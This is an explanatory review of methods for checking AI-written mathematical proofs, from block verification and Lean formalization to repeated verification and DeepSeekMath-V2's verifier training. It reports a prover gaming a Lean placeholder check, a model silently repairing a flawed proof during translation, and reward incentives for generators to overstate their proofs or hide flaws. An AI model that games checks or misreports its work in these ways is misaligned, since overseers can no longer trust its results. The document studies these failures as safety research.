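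The method should also suit the proof about 2ⁿ − 1. A module might read: "Premise: p is a prime factor of the odd number n. Conclusion: n and p − 1 have no common factor. Argument: p − 1 is smaller than p." A checker that sees only this module is much more likely to check whether p − 1 being smaller than p supports the conclusion. But the rewriting must preserve the author's argument. The model that writes the module might change "a prime factor" to "the smallest prime factor" without being asked, and the checker would then approve a proof that the author never wrote.

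The paper also argues theoretically that if modules are short, use few other modules and don't sit inside many layers of assumptions, the amount of text the checker needs for each one doesn't grow with the length of the proof. This should help, because language models tend to do worse on long inputs. But it doesn't limit how far the checker must search for a proof, since a very short module whose only argument is "this is clear" may still contain the hardest step.

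### What block verification found

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with a single model reading the whole proof, using GPT-5.4 mini for both in the main experiments. They measured recall, the share of known errors that a method finds, and precision, the share of its reported errors that match known ones. More runs usually raise recall and lower precision, because each run can only add to the reported errors.

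The olympiad-level test was *Hard2Verify*, which has 200 AI-written solutions to 80 problems. After eight runs, both methods had found around 90% of the faulty steps, but block verification had wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. When judging whole proofs, block verification caught many more of the flawed ones, but its precision was not always better than the simpler method's.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, and every reduced version did worse than the full one. Still, the model did better when it rewrote the proof as modules and graded the rewrite in one pass than when it graded the original. Some of the benefit therefore comes from stating the steps explicitly, even without checking them separately.

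The test on research mathematics used 100 papers posted online between 2023 and 2025 whose authors had later corrected a particular lemma or theorem. The papers contained 109 known errors. Block verification found more of these errors than the simpler method and raised fewer complaints that matched no known error. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors. The true precision is hard to determine because authors disclose only the errors they know about, so some of the unmatched complaints may have been right.

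A small third test avoids this problem by using reports from expert referees. It contains 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, three of them correct, with 24 errors in the others. In a single run, GPT-5.5 with block verification found 66% of the errors at a precision of 77%. The same model found 54% at a precision of 76% when it read the whole proof at once, a difference of about three errors. With repeated runs, block verification rose to 71%, while whole-proof reading hardly improved. Whole-proof reading seems to miss some errors however often it is run, and dividing up the proof seems to let the model catch a few of them.

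These gains are real, but block verification uses more computation for the same number of runs, because each run needs a call for every module, while the simpler method reads the whole proof in one call. Stronger models have also come out since, although the advantage held for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 that the team tried on a subset of the research papers. Dang and colleagues use a related idea when they extract doubtful lemmas from a proof and try to prove or disprove them in a fresh context.

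### Handing the steps to a formal checker

Block verification still relies on a language model to decide whether a step is right. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, to make that decision. A model translates each sentence in turn into a formal claim with a proof, and Isabelle checks the result together with the sentences already accepted. If a sentence fails, the system can retry it without starting again. A user can also assume a sentence is true for now and continue.

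They tested this on correct solutions to the school-level problems in GSM8K, using Llama 3 8B, a small model even then. The system verified 6.1% of the solutions on the first attempt when it translated them sentence by sentence, and 5.3% when it translated each solution as a whole. With up to ten retries per sentence, it verified 27.9%. This was progress in building formal proofs, but if used to judge written proofs, the system would have rejected more than 70% of correct solutions to easy problems.

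Hu and colleagues also edited the solutions to 100 number theory problems so that each sentence was easier to check on its own. The number of fully verified solutions rose from 6 to 12. This fits the view that explicit steps make checking easier, but the sample is small, and they edited the solutions by hand.

*Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (Hui, Xie et al., 2026) separates translating a proof from checking it. A model first puts the written proof into a structured language that still resembles prose. Fixed rules and model suggestions together then settle what the notation means. Finally, a program turns the proof into a list of "proof gaps", each a claim that must be shown to follow from certain assumptions. For a step written "we have P", the program adds the gap "P follows from everything so far" and then treats P as known. For "it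 suffices to prove P", the gap is "P implies the goal", and P becomes the new goal. If a formal prover can fill all the gaps, the theorem is proved.

Even interpreting the notation takes mathematical judgement. |x| may be the absolute value of a number or the size of a set, and the program can often tell which from the context. Unstated quantifiers are harder. One of their examples gives a formula for f(x) that contains x only as x², and then says f(x) = f(−x). This follows if the formula holds for every real x, but not if it is only known for one particular x. The written line looks the same in both cases, so the translator has to work out from the argument which one the author means.

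On 3,600 problems from Demidovich's analysis textbook, the large model Qwen3-235B produced a usable list of gaps 70.3% of the time on the first attempt and 90.4% of the time within three. A list counted as usable if its gaps were well defined, and the experiment did not test whether a prover could fill them.

The same group tested this later in *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026). They obtained 26,116 gaps from the textbook's solutions to 3,015 exercises, an average of 8.66 per exercise, which gives some idea of how much a normal written solution leaves to the reader. Lean's standard automatic tools could close only 11.2% of the gaps.

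On a sample of 280 gaps, and on the 280 exercises they came from, Xie and colleagues gave several models eight attempts at each:

| Model | Gaps proved in Lean | Whole exercises proved in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |

Filling in one step of a written solution was far easier than proving the exercise from scratch. For textbook mathematics at least, this supports the idea that a written proof spares its reader most of the work of proving the result. But a verifier has to fill every gap before it can accept a proof. If a solution has 8.66 gaps and each has an independent 87.9% chance of being filled, only about a third of correct solutions would be accepted. A checker that handles individual steps well can therefore still reject most correct proofs. This calculation is rough,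 and the short limit on each attempt probably lowered the models' success rate.

The benchmark contains only true gaps, so it can't show how the models would respond to false ones. It also drops the author's reasons. A gap records only the assumptions and the claim, and the prover may connect them in any way. In the proof about 2ⁿ − 1, the gap for the bad step would include the impossible assumption about n, and a strong enough prover could fill it. Block verification depends on a model's judgement, but it does examine the argument the author gave.

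### What a formal proof says about the written one

If the translation succeeds completely and Lean accepts the result, nobody needs to check the steps, but humans still need to judge two things that people often confuse with each other.

One task is to check that the formal statement means the same as the original. Hui and colleagues cite a study by Ospanov and colleagues that found discrepancies between the informal and formal versions of more than half the problems in miniF2F, a widely used set of contest problems. In *FormalProofBench*, Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Lean experts write the formal statements for their benchmark and other people review them. This is much less work than checking a proof, though, because a person only has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

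A proof must also be complete. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, the formal equivalent of "this is obvious". Evaluators normally search for the word and reject any proof that contains it. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B produced proofs that compiled and passed this search but still depended on the placeholder. The model did this by exploiting an older version of Lean's interface. Listing the axioms behind each proof exposed the problem. In the larger of the paper's runs, this check eliminated 8 supposed successes from ordinary sampling and 19 from a tree search. Evaluators can easily stop this kind of cheating once they know to look for it.

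A formal proof may also fail to follow the written proof it is meant to check, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this equals −1, while the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to put the argument into Lean, it quietly used the right factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a correct formal proof, so anyone who took this as a check of the written proof would have accepted an incorrect one.

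The same thing can happen in research mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine reports that a formal check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Bastounis and colleagues then compared the Lean code with OpenAI's paper. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function and its derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs five and sums a different series. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument. They claim that the Lean code is no evidence that the written proof is right, though they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

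OpenAI has responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen also thinks the Lean code solves the problem. So the theorem seems to be proved, and the dispute is about whether anyone has checked the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Like the argument from P ≠ NP, this concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out translating a typical paper faithfully. Their examples are stronger evidence, because they show current models departing from even simple text.

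How much this matters depends on what the check is for. A mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can rely on Lean and ignore the prose, but a lab that wants to train a model to write sound proofs in prose can't ignore it so easily. If the lab rewarded every written proof that another model could turn into working Lean code, it would sometimes reward flawed proofs that the translating model had corrected. A more capable translator could repair more faults, so its success would be weaker evidence that the original proof was sound.

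### Formalization in 2026

Until recently this concern was fairly theoretical, because translating research mathematics was so slow. As recently as May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues wrote that it takes experts months or years, even with a lot of help from AI.

By autumn 2026, OpenAI was turning written proofs into Lean in a day. Its statement *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) covers a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), OpenAI's models produced the written proof on October 18 and the company had a Lean version the next day. The same summary dates the written disproof of the exponential time hypothesis to October 16 and its Lean version to October 17.

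These examples show what a leading lab can do with unreleased models, but not how often it fails. The third result in the same announcement, on the existence of the quantum field theories behind particle physics, went to a committee of physicists instead, and IT之家 mentions Lean checks only for the other two. Hindustan Times reports that the third proof is 1,147 pages long. The work also wasn't always fully automatic. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says its staff helped formalize the proofs.

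Published costs are older and cover a slightly different task. Ravi and colleagues gave models 200 graduate-level problems, with the formal statement already written, and asked for a proof in Lean. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 33.5% at an average of $1.34 per problem, or about $4 per solved problem, and took more than an hour per problem. That is cheap compared with an expert's time but expensive for reinforcement learning. The models date from late 2025, so the success rate and price have probably improved a good deal.

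Experts still read proofs that Lean has accepted. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed the exponential time hypothesis, are leading a review of its disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT. They have reason to read the paper itself because, according to Root.cz, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the written proof. The weaker bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but only the written argument supports the stronger one so far.

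## Verification effort as a measure of proof quality

When nobody has a formal version of a proof, a lab has to decide how far to trust a written proof that a model has read without finding a fault. Shao and colleagues motivate DeepSeekMath-V2 with three observations about this, which differ a good deal in how much they claim:

- People can find faults in a proof without a reference solution.
- A proof is more likely to be valid if extensive checking finds no fault in it.
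- The effort it takes to find a genuine fault can stand in for the quality of the proof, and a lab can use it to improve a generator.

People can find faults in proofs, as journal referees routinely do. This does not show that people usually find them, or that models can.

If a check finds no errors in a proof, the proof is more likely to be valid, provided that flawed proofs are less likely than valid ones to pass the check. A verifier can easily meet this condition, but the condition doesn't determine how much the probability rises.

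The observation about effort is the strongest of the three, and it could be wrong even if the other two are right. It treats the amount of checking as a scale of quality that can rank even flawed proofs, and then makes that scale a training target.

### What a clean pass is worth

A verification pass is one independent run of a verifier on one proof. Suppose a share p of the proofs are valid. Among the flawed ones, a share b lie in a blind spot, meaning that this verifier misses their faults however often it runs. Each pass catches any other flawed proof with probability q. If the verifier never rejects a valid proof, Bayes' rule gives

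> chance that a proof is valid after n clean passes = p / (p + (1 − p)(b + (1 − b)(1 − q)ⁿ))

With q = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the results are:

| Clean passes | Flawed proofs that survive | Chance of validity if p = 50% | Chance of validity if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 55% | 6% |
| 8 | 25% | 80% | 17% |
| 64 | 10% | 91% | 34% |

On hard problems, where few proofs are valid, about two in three of the proofs that survive 64 clean passes are still flawed. More passes won't help, because practically all the flawed proofs that remain are in the verifier's blind spot. As n grows, (1 − q)ⁿ approaches zero and the formula approaches p / (p + (1 − p)b), a ceiling that doesn't depend on q. Shrinking the blind spot from 10% of flawed proofs to 1% would raise the ceiling in the last column from 34% to 84%.

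*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes conditions under which evidence from passed checks accumulates without limit, including a bound on each check's chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most 80% regardless of earlier results, a false claim has less than a 1% chance of passing 21 checks. Rereading a proof with the same model offers no such bound. In the example above, a flawed proof has an 82% chance of passing the first check, but one that has already passed 16 has a 96% chance of passing the next, because most flawed proofs that get that far are in the model's blind spot.

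Real faults vary in how easy they are to detect. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives each candidate answer its own chance of acceptance. Suppose the chance of catching a flawed proof in one pass were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then a share 1/(n + 1) of flawed proofs would survive n passes, which is 11% after 8 passes and 1.5% after 64. There would be no ceiling on the share caught, but each halving of the survivors would require about twice as many passes in total.

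### What false rejections cost

If each pass also has a 5% chance of raising a false objection to a valid proof, pessimistic verification, which rejects a proof on a single objection, accepts 66% of valid proofs after 8 passes and only 4% after 64. To accept about half of them after 64 passes, the verifier would need a false rejection rate of around 1% per pass.

If flawed and valid proofs attract bogus objections equally often, the objections cancel out of the formula. The surviving proofs are then as trustworthy as before, though some valid proofs are thrown away. But a polished flawed proof may attract fewer bogus objections than a rough valid one. In the extreme case where flawed proofs attract none, the chance of validity in the 50% column rises from 54% after one pass to 73% after eight, then falls to 27% after 64, so too many passes make the surviving proofs less trustworthy.

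This calculation is probably too pessimistic about real verifiers, because their false rejections aren't independent either. A verifier may raise the same objection to an unusual but valid step on every pass, and never object to a conventional proof.

### The pessimistic verification experiments

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared several ways of checking a proof repeatedly. They first released the paper in November 2025, and the models date from around then. All three of their variants reject a proof as soon as one check finds an error:

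- Simple: the model reads the whole proof several times.
- Vertical: the model sees the whole proof but concentrates on one chunk of a few lines at a time, covering each chunk once.
- Progressive: the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. It drops a proof once it finds an error, so obvious failures cost little.

The evaluation used 300 expert-graded proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a set of solutions to olympiad problems, and the 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify*. It also used QiuZhen-Bench, which was built for the study from university contests and doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5 labeled that set, so a high score on it shows agreement with GPT-5 and not necessarily correct judgment.

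Their main measure, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. These are the results for two verifiers, with the cost per proof:

| Verifier | Method | Balanced F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One pass | 0.78 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini | Simple, 12 passes | 0.87 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.85 | $0.0143 |
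| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One pass | 0.52 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Simple, 12 passes | 0.77 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.79 | $0.0049 |

Progressive checking provides most of the benefit of twelve full readings, and sometimes slightly more than all of it, with between a fifth and a third of the computation. The gain comes from catching more errors. When GPT-5-mini graded all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, progressive checking raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 92% to 85%.

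Majority voting barely helped because it discards verdicts that few passes reach, including correct reports of subtle errors. In the probability model, if each pass has a 20% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of nine passes will catch it 87% of the time, but a majority will catch it only 2% of the time.

Huang and colleagues then manually reviewed a sample of the apparent false rejections, where the verifier had rejected a proof that the expert graders had given full marks. They read 50 cases for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and judged that in 27 the verifier had found a critical error or serious gap that the graders had missed. Another 15 objections were real but minor, and 8 were nonsense. For the much smaller Qwen model, 18 of 20 were nonsense.

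So the benchmark probably understates how well the stronger models check proofs. It is hard to know by how much, because the team reviewed only the disagreements that counted against their method. They didn't review the proofs that both the verifier and the graders had accepted, where any errors that both missed would be. The 15 minor cases raise a different problem, since a rule that rejects a proof on any objection depends heavily on which flaws the verifier flags.

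The verifiers also guided repeated revision of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's solutions to the 2025 IMO. The model scored 13 points out of 42 without verification, 17 with twelve simple passes and 22 with progressive checking, which also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the simple passes. This is encouraging, but the test covered only six problems, and four of the five points between the two methods came from Problem 1. On Problem 5, both methods scored lower than the unverified solution.

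### Evidence of blind spots

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested repeated passes more generally. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, judge each proof up to 64 times, and rejected the proof if the share of negative verdicts passed a threshold. A threshold just above zero is pessimistic verification, and one half is a majority vote. For any fixed limit on false rejections, the share of flawed proofs rejected rose at first with more votes and then levelled off. More votes gave a better estimate of how likely the model was to reject each proof, but the model tended to misjudge some proofs.

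The same pattern appears outside proofs. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised a general-purpose verifier's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, with diminishing gains. Averaging reduces random error but not consistent bias.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine calls slightly raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut that rate by about a quarter. These judges saw answers with a known result, not proofs, but the contrast suggests that a lab can't assume repeated checking will help on a new kind of task.

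Barkallah and colleagues found that repeatedly reading AI-written research proofs in full uncovered almost no further errors. More recently, Nie and colleagues found a mistake in an earlier version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. The mistake had survived human review and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. But this is only one case, and it could be bad luck rather than a blind spot. If each round had a 20% chance of catching the mistake, it would still survive all 12 about 7% of the time.

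### Hidden faults and serious faults

If one verification pass catches a fault with probability q, finding it takes 1/q passes on average. Effort therefore measures how hard the fault is for the verifier to find, not how seriously it damages the proof.

The gap in the textbook proof about infinitely many primes is harmless, but an overly strict verifier might report it every time. The false step in the proof about 2ⁿ − 1 holds in every small case a reader is likely to try, so a verifier could need many passes to find it. Ranking proofs by the effort needed to find a flaw would therefore place the proof with the false step above the textbook proof.

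*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's system for the 2026 IMO, which used two differently trained versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model as verifiers. Each version judged a proof eight times, and the system accepted the proof only if all 16 judgments gave full marks. On 30 development problems, it accepted 25 proofs. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave 23 of them full marks. Of the other two, one lost a single point for a formality about quantifiers, and the other got zero because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and a counterexample refutes its answer. Both had received full marks in all 16 judgments and in eight more from a third version of the model, so verification effort did not distinguish the proof with a minor flaw from the one with a wrong answer.

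A mistake can also be hard to find but have little effect on the main result. Nie and colleagues reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. In every preprint, they found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after the corrections.

Some fatal errors are hard to see because the rest of the proof looks right. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader built on OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave high marks to solutions whose layout matched the marking scheme even though their central claim was false. Dang and colleagues describe graders that identify a fatal flaw but label it a "minor slip". Running such a grader more times won't fix this, because it has already found the flaw.

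Shao and colleagues allow for severity in their scoring, where 1 means a rigorous proof, 0.5 a proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 a fatally flawed one. Whether this helps depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose every pass detects a harmless omission in one proof and gives it 0.5, while only one pass in ten detects a fatal error in another and the rest give it 1. DeepSeek's search ranks candidates by average score, so it would rank the second proof, with 0.9, above the first, with 0.5. Taking the lowest confirmed score, as DeepSeek does when labelling training data, would put them in the right order.

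Longer proofs also take more effort to verify. Surrounding a bad step with pages of correct routine work gives the verifier more to check without fixing the step. Obscure writing has a similar effect, and rewarding a generator for passing checks would create an incentive for both.

Verification effort still tracks quality to some extent, because it reflects how many faults a proof has. A proof with five separate faults, each with a 10% chance of being caught, fails a given pass 41% of the time. Among proofs of similar length and style, one that survives more passes is probably better on average, but this is a much weaker claim than the one DeepSeek starts from.

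Verification effort also depends on the verifier. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more wrong answers when stronger models write them. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same for GPT-4o-mini, although the effect levelled off among the largest models. So saying that a proof "survived 20 passes" means little without naming the verifier, and a lab that retrains its verifier can't compare new counts with old ones.

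### Changing the checker

One way to address a verifier's blind spot is to use a different verifier. Moshkov and colleagues tested this on 300 proofs, treating the three-company jury's scores as correct. They compared three versions of Nemotron: the original, one fine-tuned on worked examples, and one trained further by reinforcement learning (RL).

| Verifiers | Favourable judgments required | False acceptance | False rejection |
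|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned and original | 16 of 16 | 3.4% | 75.6% |
| Fine-tuned and RL | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |
| Fine-tuned and RL | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

On its own, the fine-tuned version accepted eight flawed proofs. Adding eight judgments from the original model removed two of them, while adding eight from the RL version removed six. The amount of extra checking was the same, so the difference came from which model did it. The numbers are small, and a flawed proof counts here as correctly accepted if the jury also missed its flaws.

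Rejecting 81% of correct proofs is less serious than it looks, because the set contains an unusual number of difficult, high-scoring proofs and, in a search, a false rejection mostly causes delay. The rejected proof stays in the pool for revision, whereas a false acceptance stops the search on a bad proof.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports the same trade-off using human labels. Three inexpensive judges graded 435 AI-written proofs, 94 of which experts had passed. By majority vote, the judges accepted 77 of those 94 proofs, along with 21 flawed ones. Requiring all three to agree reduced the number of flawed proofs accepted to 7, but also lowered the number of valid proofs accepted to 55.

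Even models from different companies can overrate the same proofs. At the 2026 IMO, Nvidia's own verifiers and the outside jury both gave Nvidia's system about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The difference came entirely from the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot", but it was mild, since the error was only two points and the system's verifiers had never unanimously accepted either proof.

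### Confirming each reported fault

Another response is to keep looking hard for faults but check each reported fault before rejecting the proof. Shao and colleagues call this meta-verification and argue that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If it cut the rate of false objections in the earlier example from 5% to 0.5% per pass, 73% of valid proofs would survive 64 passes instead of 4%. It also separates serious faults from trivial ones, which counting passes can't do.

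Nie and colleagues built OSVerify around this idea. One part of the system reads the whole solution, then smaller and smaller pieces of it, and proposes possible errors. The other part checks each proposed error 16 times, each time deciding whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects a solution if at least one error is judged serious in enough of these checks. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes an AI system for mathematical research that follows a similar rule, in which one concrete fatal defect outweighs any number of general approvals.

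There is fairly good evidence that confirming a proposed error is easier than judging a whole solution. Nie and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on AI-written solutions to research problems. The model ranked a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one 68% of the time when it judged whole solutions and 90% of the time when it judged specific proposed errors.

They then compared OSVerify with a vote of 16 whole-proof readings by the same model, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions:

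| Test set | Flawed solutions rejected by voting | Flawed solutions rejected by OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 38% | 70% |
| *Hard2Verify* | 69% | 85% |
| Research problems | 36% | 58% |

OSVerify also did better on the research problems when both methods used the same number of tokens. Nie and colleagues chose weak models to imitate problems beyond a verifier's ability, so a current frontier model would achieve different rates. They also picked the threshold that worked best on the test sets, which inflates both methods' results. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the three sets contain only 50, 37 and 35 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allows one or two false rejections in each.

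The confirmation step can't catch an error that the search step never proposed. When Nie and colleagues trained the confirmation step by reinforcement learning, the share of flawed solutions rejected rose from 70% to 90% on the Putnam problems but didn't improve on *Hard2Verify*. The system was already rejecting nearly every *Hard2Verify* solution for which it had proposed a real error. The same model did better on *Hard2Verify* when the block verification of Barkallah and colleagues proposed the errors, rejecting 94% of the flawed solutions.

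## Training a prover against its own checker: DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, makes checking part of training, whereas progressive checking and block verification add checks to a finished model. During training, the verifier and the generator improve in turn.

Shao and colleagues thought this cycle couldn't start with the models of the time, which were too poor at judging proofs. They describe this as a missing generation-verification gap, which here means a gap in accuracy. They don't report how often models accepted flawed proofs, but they attribute the problem to training on final answers. That is plausible, because such training doesn't teach a model to look for broken steps.

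Models had the same trouble with their own work. When the team asked their generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Yet it could fix the flaws once the verifier had pointed them out.

### Teaching a verifier to score proofs

The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and post-2010 problems that ask for a proof. A variant of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a general model, wrote the candidate proofs. These were short and error-prone, so the team had the model revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs as 1 (rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The paper doesn't say how many proofs the experts scored.

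Under the marking rules, a solution that relies on a result from a paper can't get a 1 unless it also proves that result. This makes sense for olympiads, where the cited result might be the problem itself, but almost no research paper would meet this requirement.

The verifier sees the problem, the proof and these rules, but no reference solution. It writes an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a score s′. If s is the expert's score, the reward is

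> 1 − |s′ − s|

provided the response has the required format, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the verifier is 60% sure that the expert gave 0 and otherwise expects a 1. Guessing 0 earns 0.6 on average, guessing 0.5 earns 0.5 and guessing 1 earns 0.4, so it does best to commit to the likelier verdict.

The verifier's reward also falls by the same amount whether it gives full marks to a fatally flawed proof or zero to a perfect one. This is a questionable choice for a verifier that will later reward a generator, because the generator repeats whatever the verifier accepts, while a false rejection usually just wastes one good attempt.

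### Checking the verifier's reasons

This reward depends only on the verifier's score. If an expert gave 0 to the flawed proof that no n > 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1, a verifier that also gives it 0 earns the full reward, even if its stated reason is that "2ⁿ − 1 might be even". In fact, 2ⁿ − 1 is always odd, and the real fault is elsewhere. If most proofs in the training data are flawed, a verifier can do well by giving low scores with made-up reasons. Such a verifier would give a generator little help in repairing a proof.

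Shao and colleagues' answer was meta-verification. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict the ratings. An analysis gets 0 if every fault it reports is bogus and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the faults are real but the score doesn't match them or the wording is inaccurate. The verifier's reward then became

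> (1 − |s′ − s|) × (meta-verifier's rating of the analysis)

with the same condition on format. The invented objection to the proof about 2ⁿ − 1 now earns 1 × 0 = 0. A single model learned both jobs.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. This is probably a real improvement, but the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so ratings from experts would have been much better evidence.

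The ratings also ignore missed faults. The meta-verifier's instructions tell it to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. The rise from 0.85 to 0.96 therefore means that the verifier invented fewer faults, but doesn't show whether it missed fewer real ones. Only the score penalizes missed faults. Other verifiers also commonly reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the tested models' average balanced F1 fell by 9.0 points once a meta-verifier also compared their reasons with experts' notes.

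### Rewarding a generator for admitting faults

At its simplest, the generator's reward is the verifier's score for its proof. To cure the generator of calling everything correct, DeepSeek had it follow each proof with a self-assessment, in the verifier's format and under the same marking rules. The verifier scores the proof as s, and the generator scores it as s′. If the response has the right format, the reward is

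> 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × (meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment)

Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw and the verifier catches it, so s = 0. If the generator also scores the proof 0 and describes the flaw accurately, its reward is 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If it scores the proof as perfect (s′ = 1), the middle factor in the second term is 0, and so is the reward. The table gives the main cases, assuming the meta-verifier rates the self-assessment 1.

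| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The generator receives less than a third as much reward for honestly admitting failure as for a correct proof on its own, so its best strategy is to find and fix its mistakes before it answers. The prompt includes an instruction to do this, along with the warning "If you cheat, we will know".

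In the last row of the table, the generator has found a fatal flaw that the verifier missed. It receives 0.76 if it reports the flaw and 1 if it does not. The 0.24 difference is the reward for agreeing with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right.

The generator doesn't need much confidence to give its own proof a 1, either. If we ignore half marks, it gains by claiming a 1 whenever it estimates that the verifier is more likely than not to agree.

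In each round of training, the team first improved the verifier, then used it as the starting point for the generator. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that could both check and write proofs. This saves training, and a model that has learned to find faults may well write better proofs. But because the generator is built from the verifier, the two are likely to miss the same errors.

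### Labels without human graders

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to label each proof. The team first gave the experts a batch of the verifier's analyses to work from. Then they automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
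3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis reports a confirmed fault, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the data.

Suppose n is 8, k is 2, and the eight analyses give the scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. If the meta-verifier confirms both zeros, the label is 0. If it confirms only one of them, the proof is sent to an expert or discarded. If it rejects the problems reported in all three analyses that scored below 1, the label is 1.

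In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found the labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They don't say how many labels they checked, how often the experts agreed, or in which direction the errors went. They also don't give the values of n, m and k.

These values matter a good deal. The next table uses invented detection rates for a proof with one fatal fault. It assumes that k is 2, and that the meta-verifier always confirms the fault when an analysis reports it and never confirms a fault that isn't there.

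| Chance that one analysis finds the fault | Number of analyses | Chance of label 0 | Chance of no automatic label | Chance of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| 2% | 16 | 4% | 24% | 72% |
| 2% | 64 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| 0% | Any | 0% | 0% | 100% |

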